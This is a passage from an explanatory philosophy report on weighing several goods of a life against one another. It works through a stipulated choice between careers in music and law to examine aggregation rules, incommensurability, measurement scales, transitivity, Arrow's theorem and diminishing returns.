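# Weighing the goods of a life against one another: aggregation, incommensurability, parity and advice

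## What is being compared when two lives or options are weighed

Many theories of well-being hold that several different things make a life go well, such as pleasure, friendship and achievement. Anyone who accepts such a theory has to weigh these goods when choosing between two careers or two cities, because the option with more of one often has less of another. Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, traces this problem to Plato's *Philebus*, where Socrates and Protarchus compare a life of pleasure with a life of knowledge and eventually agree that the best life mixes the two. It is harder to say how much of one good makes up for a shortage of the other.

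The comparison concerns *prudential value*, which is what is good for a person, as distinct from what is morally good or good for the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a gift to charity, which may be morally good and good for the recipients but may or may not be good for the giver. The goods being weighed are also good in themselves, not merely useful. Money helps a life only through what it brings, so a salary counts only through the pleasures or free evenings it pays for. Listing the salary as a further good would count those things twice.

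### Several goods or one

*Pluralism about well-being* is the view that at least two different kinds of thing are good for a person in themselves. A theory can list many goods without being pluralist. As Heathwood explains, a philosopher might list ten worthwhile aims and say that each is good because it is a rational aim, in which case a single feature explains why all of them are good. A pluralist thinks that friendship is good for people because it is friendship, and achievement because it is achievement.

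Part of the case for pluralism comes from Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that feeds a person pleasant and convincing illusions for the rest of their life. Many people judge that this life would be worse than an ordinary, less pleasant one, and conclude that pleasure cannot be the only good. That conclusion may be right, but it doesn't establish pluralism, because, as Heathwood points out, someone who thinks desire satisfaction is the only good can explain the same judgement. Most people want to do things, and the machine gives them only the impression of doing them.

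The best-known pluralist theories are *objective list theories*, which hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher 2013) lists achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (Rice 2013) mentions loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure. *The Desirability of the Good* (Reichlin 2025) lists six goods: friendship and other affectionate relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health. Close relationships and achievement appear on all three lists. Reichlin leaves out pleasure, doubting that it belongs because the satisfaction it gives seldom lasts.

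None of this determines how the items trade off. Fletcher says explicitly that he makes no claim about the relative importance of the goods on his list, and he describes how widely two people who accept it could still disagree. One might hold that all the goods count equally and that some degree of any one of them is enough for a good life. The other might hold that a life without certain goods can never be good, however much it has of the rest. Reichlin treats this openness as an advantage, because a theory with no hierarchy among its goods lets different people set different priorities. But it offers little help to someone who is still working out what their priorities are.

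T. M. Scanlon thought that a theory of well-being would have to explain how its elements compare, and that such a theory is unlikely because too much depends on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being responds that people plainly do weigh one part of their well-being against another, as when they consider a highly paid job many miles from their friends and family. That is true, but it doesn't resolve Scanlon's doubt about whether a general theory could explain how to weigh them.

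Hedonism, the view that well-being consists in the balance of pleasure over pain, avoids the difficulty by having only one good. Fletcher describes it as a list with one entry. Jeremy Bentham held that the value of a pleasure depends on its duration and intensity. Friendship and achievement matter to a hedonist only as sources of pleasure. Hedonists must still compare pleasures with one another, and Franz Brentano ridiculed the idea that the enjoyment of a good cigar, multiplied 127 times, might equal the enjoyment of a Beethoven symphony. Heathwood replies that one pleasure may be stronger than another even if there is no such exact ratio between them. Unlike a pluralist, a hedonist never needs a rate of exchange between pleasure and anything else.

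### Music and Law

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz imagined a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, his verdict was that neither career seems better, nor do they seem equally good. The version below keeps the two careers, adds scores on three goods, and assumes no verdict.

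| | Pleasure | Friendship | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Law | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The scores run from 0 to 10 and are stipulated rather than measured. Each score represents how much of a good the person's life would contain if they took that career, with 0 meaning none. The table leaves out pain, loneliness and other things that are bad for a person, much as Fletcher's list covers only the positive side of well-being.

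Law leads Music by 1 on pleasure and by 3 on friendship, while Music leads by 5 on achievement. A hedonist counts only pleasure and so recommends Law. A pluralist who accepts all three goods can so far say only that neither career leads on all of them.

### The value, the career and the question

Friendship, pleasure and achievement are *values*, and a career in law is a *bearer* of value, something that has such values in it to various degrees. The *covering consideration* is the respect in which someone compares two bearers. For Music and Law, it is how well a life goes for the person living it. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, argues that no comparison makes sense without a covering consideration. One stick can be longer or heavier than another, but it cannot simply be greater. Similarly, two careers might not be comparable in terms of well-being even though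 one is clearly better for economic security.

One predictable mistake people make when they confuse these is to rank the values and assume that this also ranks the careers. "Friendship matters more than achievement" may be true in general, but it does not show that Law is better than Music, since the careers differ in how much of each good they contain. Chang gives a sharper example. Human life seems obviously more valuable than a good meal, yet an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day, but works 16 and spends some of the remaining time dining well, has not misjudged the value of either.

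Another mistake is to change the covering consideration halfway through. In the *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on the subject, Chang describes a judge at a piano competition who must choose between two players on musical talent. The judge cannot defend the decision by saying that the winner has the better reputation or played the judge's favourite Chopin. Likewise, someone who picks Law to please their parents has stopped asking how well their own life would go, unless pleasing their parents is part of what makes it go well.

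Philosophers disagree about how much the covering consideration contributes to a comparison. On a view that Chang attributes to Raz and James Griffin, among others, "prudential value" may be just a name for a group of goods that have their own order of importance. Chang replies that accomplishment looks more important than pleasure only to people who already have a certain conception of a good life, and that someone devoted to luxury will think pleasure more important. If Chang is right, people who ask "which career is better for me?" already assume a conception of a good life that partly settles the answer, and two people who use the same words may be asking different questions.

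### What the numbers can carry

How much one can do with a score depends on its kind of scale. An *ordinal* scale gives only order, as finishing places in a race show who came first but not by how much. An *interval* scale adds equal steps. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 20 to 30, but 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30 because the zero on that scale is arbitrary, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains. A *ratio* scale has a zero that means "none", so a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick.

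Scales differ in how one can change their numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale, one can replace the numbers with any others that keep the order. On an interval scale, one can only multiply by a positive number and add a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. On a ratio scale, one can only multiply by a positive number. If the achievement scores were ordinal, someone could rewrite 9 and 4 as 5 and 4 without losing any information, and Music's large lead would shrink to a single point. Any argument that appeals to the size of a lead therefore needs at least an interval scale. Questionnaires do not automatically provide one, because when people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no reason to assume that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7. The Music and Law table makes the generous assumption that every column has a ratio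 scale.

Even so, each column has its own unit, so Music's 9 for achievement is not "more" than Law's 6 for friendship. Heathwood compares asking whether a person got more enjoyment or more understanding out of yesterday to asking whether the speed of the earth is greater than its size. Comparing scores across columns requires *weights*, numbers that fix how much a unit of one good counts against a unit of another, and the table contains none.

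### Complete and transitive orderings

Most theories of choice assume that the relation "at least as good as" orders the options, and that this ordering has two properties. One is *completeness*, which means that for any two options A and B, either A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A. If both hold, A and B are equally good. A diner who can compare any two dishes on a menu has a complete ordering of the menu. A diner who knows only that the soup is best has an incomplete ordering, but can still choose the soup.

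The ordering is *transitive* if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes how preferences can fail to be transitive when a person compares things one feature at a time. In its example, three boxes of Christmas ornaments each hold a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer's preferences are circular because the buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each pair, the buyer finds the other two colours equally attractive.

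The usual argument that circular preferences are irrational concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for each swap to a preferred stamp. After three swaps the collector holds the original stamp and is 30 cents poorer. Critics have questioned the argument's assumption that the collector would always pay some sum to trade up.

Any rule that gives each career, such as Music or Law, a single overall number yields a complete and transitive ordering. For any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, and if a is larger than b and b is larger than c, then a is larger than c. Using an overall score therefore rules out from the start the possibility that Raz thought his example showed.

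### Two senses of "incommensurable"

The word "incommensurable" began in Greek geometry. The Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal. Chang uses the word in a sense derived from this one, calling two values incommensurable when no single unit measures both. Raz uses it in a stronger sense. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incommensurable values quotes him as defining two things as incommensurable if it is false that "either one is better than the other or they are of equal value".

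Two things can be comparable even if they have no common unit of measurement. The diagonal of a square is longer than its side, although the ratio of their lengths cannot be expressed in whole numbers. As Chang puts it in the 1997 essay, one option can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. Law might likewise be the better career even if friendship and achievement have no common unit.

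From here on, this report uses "incommensurable" in Raz's sense, for two options when neither is better and they are not equally good. It uses "no common unit" for the weaker idea that two options can't be measured in the same unit. *Incomparable* is stronger than both, and applies when no positive value relation holds between two options at all. If "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only such relations, incommensurable options are always incomparable. Some philosophers believe in a fourth relation, called parity, and on their view options that are on a par are incommensurable but still comparable.

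A pluralist list of goods doesn't settle how much weight each good has or whether their values can be compared. One argument from pluralism to incommensurability is that amounts of enjoyment and amounts of understanding can't be compared, so their values can't be either. Heathwood sets out the reply that if a state of enjoyment is good for someone, it is good for them by some amount, and the same is true of a state of understanding. Both are amounts of prudential value, so one is greater or they are equal. A pluralist can deny that the goods share any common kind of value, but it is then hard to say in what sense they all make the same life better. The reply is probably more vulnerable at its first step, which assumes that goodness comes in definite amounts. Chang rejects the number-like picture of value behind that assumption.

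### The steps of the task

Once someone choosing between Music and Law has fixed the covering consideration and has the scores, the remaining steps follow a rough order.

1. Choose an *aggregation rule*, a rule that takes an option's scores on each good and returns how good the option is overall. The simplest adds up weighted scores. Others let each further unit of a good count for less, reward a balance between goods, or put one good ahead of any amount of another.
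2. Find the weights. One approach looks for a common currency, such as people's own ratings of how satisfied they are with their lives. Another asks what trade-offs this particular person would accept.
3. If the comparison stays unsettled, find out why. The person may lack information, the word "better" may be vague, or the careers may really be incommensurable. One test is to improve one career slightly and see whether it now wins.
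4. Choose anyway, perhaps with no best option available, and perhaps knowing that the career will change what the person cares about.

When a friend, careers counsellor or AI system takes on any of these steps for someone else, the adviser should also show which weights went into the advice and whose they were.

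## Adding up the goods: scores, units and weights

The simplest aggregation rule multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

V = w1·g1 + w2·g2 + w3·g3

How good a career is overall is V = w1g1 + w2g2 + w3g3, where g1, g2 and g3 are its scores on pleasure, friendship and achievement, and w1, w2 and w3 are the weights on those goods. If every weight is 1, Music comes to 4 + 3 + 9 = 16 and Law to 5 + 6 + 4 = 15, so Music is better. Someone who cares more about friendship might give pleasure a weight of 0.2, friendship 0.5 and achievement 0.3. Music then comes to 0.8 + 1.5 + 2.7 = 5.0 and Law to 1.0 + 3.0 + 1.2 = 5.2, so Law is better.

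Given the gaps between the two careers' scores, Law wins whenever w1 + 3·w2 is greater than 5·w3. If pleasure and achievement both have a weight of 1, Law wins once the weight on friendship exceeds 4/3. A person who feels sure that friendship counts for more than either pleasure or achievement, but can't say whether by a fifth or by a half, doesn't know which career the rule recommends.

The rule depends on three strong assumptions. Each good must be measured on at least an interval scale. The rate of exchange between goods must stay fixed, so that under equal weights a point of friendship makes up for a lost point of achievement whether the person has many friends or none. And what a point of one good adds must not depend on how much of the other goods the person has. Most of the philosophical objections concern this last assumption, but practical problems arise earlier, with the units.

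### A choice of unit is a hidden weight

Suppose a careers questionnaire scores friendship out of 20 instead of 10 and leaves the other columns alone. Music's friendship score becomes 6 and Law's becomes 12. With a weight of 1 on everything, Music now totals 19 and Law 21, so the recommendation switches from Music to Law even though neither life has changed. Doubling a column's scores has the same effect as doubling its weight, and halving the weight would undo it. A claim such as "friendship and achievement matter equally" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much of each is being compared.

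One common remedy is to rescale every column so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 10. If Music and Law are the only options, Law gets 10 for pleasure and 10 for friendship, Music gets 10 for achievement, and Law wins by 20 to 10. Rescaling makes a one-point lead in the original pleasure scores count as much as a five-point lead in the original achievement scores. It also makes the result depend on which other options are included. Suppose the person now considers a third career, Teaching.

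| | Pleasure | Friendship | Achievement | Total with equal weights | Total after stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 4 | 3 | 9 | 16 | 12.5 |
| Law | 5 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 13.3 |
| Teaching | 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 | 14 |

Teaching ranks first after stretching, although it ties with Law on the original scores. Law's lead over Music also shrinks from 10 points to less than 1, because Teaching sets a new maximum for pleasure and a new minimum for friendship.

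Sarch (2009), in *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, suggests a more principled way to match units. Sarch's theory has two goods, happiness and success in worthwhile projects, and Sarch proposes sizing their units so that a rational person would be indifferent between gaining one unit of happiness and one unit of success. Equal weights are then correct by construction, but we still have to find out which gains a rational person would be indifferent between. Sarch notes that it would be circular to define a rational person as someone who always maximises their own welfare, and instead proposes collecting intuitive judgements about many trade-offs and looking for a theory that fits them as well as possible. Sarch admits this would be long and hard but sees no reason why it could not work in principle. That seems fair, but the proposal does not yet give someone choosing a career a rate for trading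 happiness against success.

### Using rankings only

One might try to avoid the trouble with units by only ranking the careers on each good. The ranking is Teaching, Law, Music on pleasure; Law, Music, Teaching on friendship; and Music, Teaching, Law on achievement. Rescaling the columns doesn't change these rankings.

The obvious way to combine them is by majority rule, so that one career beats another if it is better on most of the goods. Law beats Music on pleasure and friendship, and Music beats Teaching on friendship and achievement. But Teaching beats Law on pleasure and achievement, so whichever career the person picks, another beats it on two of the three goods. The person is in the same trap as the stamp collector, without being confused about the goods themselves.

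Some people may choose this way. The mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between pairs of imaginary marriage partners. Partner x was very intelligent, plain-looking and well off, partner y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and partner z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. On two of the three qualities, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. The students preferred x to y by 39 to 23, y to z by 57 to 5, and z to x by 33 to 29. A group can have circular preferences like these even if each member ranks the partners consistently, so the individual answers matter more. Seventeen students had circular preferences themselves, all preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. The other 45 gave consistent rankings. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot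 reflect people's preferences even approximately.

That conclusion goes further than the data allow. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, list May's experiment among many studies that count circular answers and treat the count as a measure of irrationality. They object that people's preferences may change from one question to the next while being consistent at each moment. They imagine a dissertation adviser who picks a meeting place three times a week, always choosing the one nearest to that day's classroom. Over the term, the adviser seems to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time.

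The same thing could have happened to May's students. Suppose a student judges each pair by whichever quality is on their mind, with intelligence, looks and wealth equally likely each time. At any moment this student has a consistent ranking. Across the three questions, though, they would give May's circle 8 times in 27 and the reverse circle only once in 27, so the one-sided pattern is not much evidence of circular preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues use a stricter test. If every choice comes from some consistent ranking, then the share choosing x over y, plus the share choosing y over z, minus the share choosing x over z, cannot exceed 1. For May's students the figure is 0.63 + 0.92 − 0.47 = 1.08, but with only 62 people an excess that small could easily arise by chance.

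Later evidence mostly points the same way. Regenwetter and colleagues reexamined more than 20 studies, many of them designed to provoke circular choices, and found that the data from many of the studies fit consistent preferences. *Transitive Mate Preferences* returned to May's subject with repeated choices between pairs of potential romantic partners, and compared four models that require consistent preferences with four that don't. The models that require consistency explained the choices better overall. So people probably rarely or never settle these questions by counting the qualities on each side. Whether or not people use it, counting how many goods favor each option is a poor rule for choosing a career, because it can fail to produce a ranking.

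Some cleverer way of combining the rankings might avoid the circle. The economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem puts a limit on what any such method can do. Arrow was writing about voters, but the theorem applies equally well if each good is treated as a voter. Suppose there are at least three careers and at least two goods, and we want a rule that takes only the goods' rankings and returns a complete and transitive ordering of the careers. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

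- It works whatever rankings the goods happen to give.
- If one career ranks above another on every good, it ranks above it overall.
- The overall order of two careers depends only on how the goods rank those two.
- No single good always gets its way.

The Borda count shows what giving up one of these conditions involves. With three careers, it gives a career two points for each first place and one for each second place. Music, Law and Teaching then get 3 points each, which avoids the circle. But if Teaching is not an option and a first place is worth one point, Law beats Music by 2 to 1. Adding Teaching turns Law's win into a tie with Music, which breaks the third condition. Giving up the fourth condition instead would mean that one good settles every comparison between careers that differ on it, which is drastic for anyone who thinks several goods matter.

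The other way out is to use more than rankings. The encyclopedia article *Arrow's impossibility theorem* notes that the theorem doesn't apply to voting rules in which voters grade the candidates, although Arrow at first dismissed the information in such grades as meaningless. For goods, the grades must also be comparable from one good to another. Amartya Sen showed that a version of Arrow's result still holds when the differences between each voter's grades are meaningful but can't be compared across voters. So anyone who wants an ordering of careers that meets reasonable conditions has to ask how much pleasure is worth how much friendship.

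### What independence requires

Even when the units are settled, the additive rule assumes that the goods make separate contributions. A precise condition, *independence*, captures most of this assumption. An ordering of lives satisfies independence if, whenever two lives contain the same amounts of some goods, changing those amounts equally in both lives never alters which life is better.

Music scores 4 for pleasure and 9 for achievement, while Teaching scores 7 and 6. Suppose that both careers also score 3 for friendship, and that someone judges Music's mixture better. Independence then requires them to prefer Music's mixture even if both careers came with no friendship at all. But if they think that achievement is hollow without anyone to share it with, while pleasure is still pleasant, they might well prefer Teaching's mixture in that case. If that reversal is reasonable, no additive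 rule can represent how the three goods make this person's life better.

The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that independence is nearly enough to guarantee an additive rule. Suppose there are three or more goods, each of which sometimes makes a difference, and they can occur in any combination. If the ordering of lives is complete, transitive and free of sudden jumps, and independence holds for every group of goods, then there is a function for each good such that one life is better than another exactly when its functions add up to a higher total. With only two goods, the proof needs a further condition. The functions can be curved, so each extra unit of a good can count for less than the last. The weighted sum at the start of this section is the special case in which every function is a straight line through zero whose slope is the good's weight.

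### Wholes and their parts

G. E. Moore gave the best-known reason to doubt that values add up. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that the value of some wholes, which he called *organic unities*, differs from the sum of the values of their parts. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little value by itself, and so does bare consciousness, but that being conscious of a beautiful object is very valuable. Moore was concerned with what is good in itself rather than what is good for a person, but the idea easily extends to the latter. A musician's success, for example, can mean more because old friends are in the audience.

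Adding is still possible, as Moore himself allowed, if one takes the values of the parts and adds a further value that the whole has as a whole. For the three goods in the career example, that might mean an extra term for friendship and achievement together. Each extra term needs its own weight. Three goods have three pairs and one triple, which makes seven weights instead of three, and ten goods have 45 pairs alone. With enough extra terms, the formula can fit any set of judgements, and it then no longer helps anyone to make them.

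In *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), Shelly Kagan criticised arguments that assume each factor adds a separate, fixed amount to an act's wrongness. Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. If the cases seem equally bad, they conclude that the factor never matters. Kagan objected that a factor may matter in one setting and not in another. Killing usually seems worse than letting someone die, yet killing an attacker in self-defence may seem no worse than letting the attacker die. If killing always added the same amount of wrongness, the self-defence cases would have to differ too.

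Kagan was writing about right and wrong, but the same mistake is easy to make with careers. A counsellor might ask someone how much pleasure they would give up for another point of achievement, "other things being equal", and enter the answer as a weight. That answer holds for the amount of friendship the person had in mind, presumably the amount they have now. If friendship affects how much achievement is worth, the weight may be wrong for Law, where the person would have twice as much friendship as in Music.

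Sarch makes the objection specifically about well-being. On the simplest two-part theory, a person's welfare is their happiness plus their success in worthwhile projects. A life without any enjoyment could therefore be as good as you like, provided it contained enough success. Sarch finds this implausible, and uses two characters to illustrate the opposite problem. Jerry gets an enormous amount of pleasure, X, from reading a worthless magazine and achieves almost nothing. Kerry has X/4 of pleasure and X/4 of success, for a total of X/2. The simple sum makes Jerry's life twice as good as Kerry's, but Sarch thinks Kerry's success might well make up for the missing pleasure.

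Sarch accepts that readers who don't share the intuition may not be troubled. A less drastic response than abandoning addition is to say that each further unit of pleasure adds less than the one before, which would lower Jerry's total without making pleasure's value depend on success. The case of the joyless achiever is harder to explain this way, unless there is a limit to what success can contribute by itself.

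Sarch's own solution, the *discount/inflation rule*, makes each good change how much the other is worth. Welfare is still a sum of two contributions, one from happiness and one from success:

w = h^f(a) + a^g(h)

Here h is the amount of happiness, a is the amount of success, and each is raised to a power that depends on the other. If success is exactly at a minimum respectable level, the power on happiness is 1, so the happiness score is unchanged. Below that level the power falls towards 0, and above it rises towards 2. A happiness score of 100 would contribute 10 if the power were 0.5, 100 if it were 1, and 1,000 if it were 1.5. The power on success depends on happiness in the same way. For amounts below zero the effects are reversed, so success reduces the harm done by unhappiness. Sarch prefers this rule to one on which nobody can pass a certain level of welfare without enough of both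 goods, because under that rule a tiny gain in success could cause a large jump in welfare. Sarch also calls the discount/inflation rule particularly promising in a later article, *Multi‐Component Theories of Well‐being and Their Structure* (2012).

The rule handles Jerry well, since his lack of success discounts his pleasure, but it makes the problem of units worse. Suppose one life has happiness and success both at 3, exactly the minimum respectable levels, so it scores 3 + 3 = 6. Another has happiness of 16 and success of 1, with powers of 0.5 on happiness and 1.5 on success, so it scores 4 + 1 = 5. Now measure both goods in units a hundred times smaller and convert the minimum levels to match. The balanced life scores 300 + 300 = 600, while the lopsided one scores 40 + 1,000 = 1,040 and ranks higher. Shrinking every unit by the same factor can therefore change the order under Sarch's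 rule, though it never does under a weighted sum, and matching the unit of happiness to the unit of success doesn't prevent this. A defender of the rule needs some reason to prefer one size of unit, and it is hard to see what that could be.

In *The Elements of Well-Being* (2015), Brad Hooker lists pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy as separate goods, and denies that they have to be combined to benefit anyone. Derek Parfit had suggested that neither pleasure nor worthwhile activity is worth much alone, and that what is good for someone is to have both together. Sarch tests a milder version of this view with Jack and Jill, who have equal amounts of pleasure and equal success in worthwhile projects. Jill's pleasure comes from her projects, while Jack's comes from a trashy magazine. Anyone who thinks that enjoying worthwhile things is best will say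 that Jill is much better off. Sarch thinks she is at most slightly better off.

Hooker's position is easier to accept than full independence because Hooker claims only that each good can benefit someone without the others, which leaves open whether the others affect the size of the benefit. Sarch's rule is consistent with this, since it assigns some welfare to both a happy failure and a joyless success. Someone can therefore agree with Hooker that success benefits the musician even if they are lonely, and still think it would benefit them more if they had company.

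### Adding up over time

The scores for Music and Law summarise whole careers, so they already involve another kind of sum, over years. *Well-Being and Time* (Velleman 1991) argues that this sum can also mislead. It compares a life that begins with deprivation and struggle and ends in success and a peaceful retirement with one that goes from a blissful childhood to misery in old age. Even if the two lives contain equal amounts of moment-by-moment well-being, Velleman expects most people to think the improving life better. If a life's value were the sum of the well-being in its moments, that judgement would be wrong by definition.

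One reply is that people who prefer the improving life tacitly assume that joys and miseries are more intense in adulthood. Velleman doubts this, since people would be more likely to explain their preference by saying that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. He also doesn't think that late goods matter more simply for being late. A politician asked only whether to have ten good years in their thirties or their fifties would probably be indifferent. Velleman thinks what matters is how events relate to one another. A politician whose years of toil end in electoral victory and one whose toil ends with a lottery win may be equally well off from day to day, but only the first succeeded through their own efforts.

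Velleman's examples are persuasive evidence that the order of events matters, but they don't refute the additive rule for goods. Someone might say that the victorious politician has more achievement, because achievement includes earning one's success. For Music and Law, that would mean scoring achievement over the career as a whole, because an average of good and bad years would miss the difference between a slow rise and an early peak. If the order of events matters in ways that no good on the list captures, the list needs another item or the total is incomplete.

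In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel asks what it would mean for well-being to have a sum. The question is mainly about adding up different people's well-being, but the method also applies within a life. People can meaningfully add lengths because laying rods end to end is a physical operation that matches addition. Hardness numbers on the Mohs scale can't be meaningfully added in this way. Diamond's number is the sum of the numbers for topaz and gypsum, but that doesn't mean diamond is as hard as the two combined.

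Well-being is like length only if its bearers can be joined in a way that behaves like laying rods end to end. The joined items would need a complete and transitive ordering, and a part common to two of them would have to cancel out, as in the independence condition above. No item could be infinitely better than another. Nebel considers joining stretches of a life, whole lives, and basic facts about what is good for people, and each option has controversial implications. For example, if the stretches of a life add up, their order cannot matter, because a + b equals b + a, but Velleman holds that it does. Nebel remains unsure whether there is such a thing as the sum of well-being.

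A person choosing between Music and Law needs to know only which career is better, and Debreu's conditions are enough for an additive formula to rank the two correctly. Scores of 16 for Music and 15 for Law could correctly place Music higher even if it made no sense to say that a life in music contains sixteen units of well-being.

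## Diminishing returns and balance between goods

A weighted sum keeps the rate of exchange between goods fixed, however much of each the person has. Two ideas could explain why that seems wrong. One is *diminishing marginal value*, which means that each further unit of a good adds less than the one before, whatever else the life contains. The other is that balance is good in itself, so that a life with a reasonable mix of goods is better than those goods would make it separately. Both ideas favour well-rounded lives, so they are easy to confuse.

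### A formula for each idea

To represent diminishing marginal value, one replaces each score in the sum with a function that rises ever more slowly (a *concave* function):

V = u1(g1) + u2(g2) + u3(g3)

The square root is one such function. The first unit of friendship then adds 1, the second adds 0.41 and the tenth adds 0.16.

To represent the value of balance, one can keep the plain sum and subtract a penalty for unevenness:

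V = g1 + g2 + g3 − k × (highest score − lowest score)

Here k is the penalty for each point of difference between a life's highest and lowest scores. Music's scores run from 3 to 9 and Law's from 4 to 6, so Music gets 16 − 6k and Law gets 15 − 2k. Law ranks higher if k is greater than 1/4.

The two formulas differ in whether the goods affect one another's value. *Bayesian Inference for Multidimensional Welfare Comparisons* (2024) describes a class of welfare functions in which education, mental health and happiness are neither substitutes nor complements, so the value of a little more of one doesn't depend on how much there is of the others. Any sum of separate functions, one for each good, has this property however sharply the functions curve, but the penalty formula doesn't.

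Suppose one life has 5 of pleasure and 5 of achievement, another has 2 of pleasure and 9 of achievement, and both have 5 of friendship. With k at 1/5, the even life scores 15 and the lopsided one 14.6. If both lives lose all their friendship, the even life falls to 9 and the lopsided one to 9.2, so the order reverses. This happens because both lives are now unbalanced anyway, and evenness between pleasure and achievement no longer helps as much. Judgements that reverse in this way violate the independence condition from the previous section, so diminishing returns alone can't explain them. If someone's judgements never reverse, diminishing returns may be enough to explain them.

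### Less pleasure or less value

The diminishing value of a good is also easy to confuse with the diminishing pleasure or usefulness that people get from something else. A second holiday in the same year may be half as enjoyable as the first, in which case it adds half as much to the pleasure score. Taking the square root of that score because second holidays are less fun would count the drop twice.

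Diminishing marginal value is the stronger claim that the second holiday would improve the life less than the first even if it gave exactly as much pleasure. Facts about boredom and habituation can't establish this. According to a post on the psychology blog Replication Index, satisfaction with better housing or a higher income may fade as people get used to it and raise their standards, while close relationships may be less prone to this. That could be a good reason to predict a lower pleasure score for a career chosen for its salary, but it doesn't settle how much each point of pleasure is worth.

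### Music and Law with diminishing returns

With equal weights, the result for Music and Law depends on how quickly returns diminish.

| Rule | Music | Law | Better career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 16 | 15 | Music |
| Sum of square roots | 6.73 | 6.69 | Music |
| Sum of cube roots | 5.110 | 5.114 | Law |
| Sum of natural logarithms | 4.68 | 4.79 | Law |

The first three rules raise each score to a power (1, 1/2 or 1/3) and add up the results. As the power shrinks towards zero, rules of this kind approach the logarithmic rule. The verdict switches from Music to Law at a power of about 0.36. The power determines how much someone's amount of a good must grow before a further unit is worth half as much as it was. The amount must quadruple with square roots, double with logarithms, and roughly triple at the switching point.

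So a person choosing between these careers would have to know whether the value of an extra point halves before or after the amount triples. Few people could answer that confidently, and the choice of curve is as much a judgement about value as the choice of weights. *Evolution of global inequality in well-being* (2024) combines three dimensions of well-being with a closely related formula and treats its parameters as value judgements.

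Curved functions don't solve the problem of units either. If the questionnaire scores friendship out of 20 instead of 10, the sum of square roots becomes 7.45 for Music and 7.70 for Law, and the recommendation switches from Music to Law.

### Multiplying the goods

Adding the logarithms of the scores ranks lives in the same order as multiplying the scores. Music's product is 4 × 3 × 9 = 108 and Law's is 5 × 6 × 4 = 120, so Law ranks higher. The United Nations' Human Development Index similarly uses the *geometric mean*, which for three scores is the cube root of their product.

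Multiplying a life's scores for each good ranks lives exactly as adding the logarithms of those scores does. The product seems to reward balance, since an extra point of friendship adds more to it when achievement is high, but a ranking alone can't show whether it expresses a value of balance or merely diminishing returns on each good. The two interpretations would differ only if the sizes of the gaps between lives meant something, and the difference doesn't matter for choosing a career.

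*Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) sorts rules by how far one good can make up for another. A plain sum is fully compensatory, because a point gained on one good always offsets a point lost on another. The geometric mean is partially compensatory. Doubling one score offsets halving another, so the lower a score is, the more of another good it takes to offset losing one more point. Taking the lowest score is non-compensatory, because nothing makes up for a shortage of the scarcest good. This rule would give Music 3 and Law 4.

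Multiplying has an advantage over adding because the choice of unit doesn't affect the comparison. If friendship is scored out of 20, Music's product becomes 216 and Law's becomes 240, which is the same ratio as before. For the same reason, multiplying a good's scores by a constant doesn't give it more weight, so the weights have to be exponents. If pleasure and friendship keep an exponent of 1, Music overtakes Law once achievement's exponent exceeds about 1.13.

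Multiplying scores only works if zero really means "none". If the friendship scale ran from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, every friendship score would go up by 1. A plain sum would still put Music ahead by one point, but the products would become 4 × 4 × 9 = 144 for Music and 5 × 7 × 4 = 140 for Law, which reverses the result. Many questionnaires start at 1, and few have a lowest answer that clearly means the good is completely absent.

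Multiplying the scores also makes a life worthless if it entirely lacks one of the goods. Sarch describes Bill, who is indifferent to everything and has no projects, but has a birth defect that makes him enjoy small things such as walking across a room. Sarch uses this case against theories on which well-being consists only of success in worthwhile projects, since Bill's life seems to have at least some value for him. The case counts equally against multiplying, because a score of 0 for achievement would make Bill's life no better than one with no pleasure, friends or achievements. Adding 1 to every score before multiplying would avoid this, but the result would then depend on the choice of unit again.

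The penalty for unevenness doesn't make such a life worthless, but it depends heavily on units because it compares scores for different goods. If friendship is scored out of 20, Law's scores run from 4 to 12 and look less balanced than Music's, which run from 4 to 9.

### Well-rounded and specialised lives

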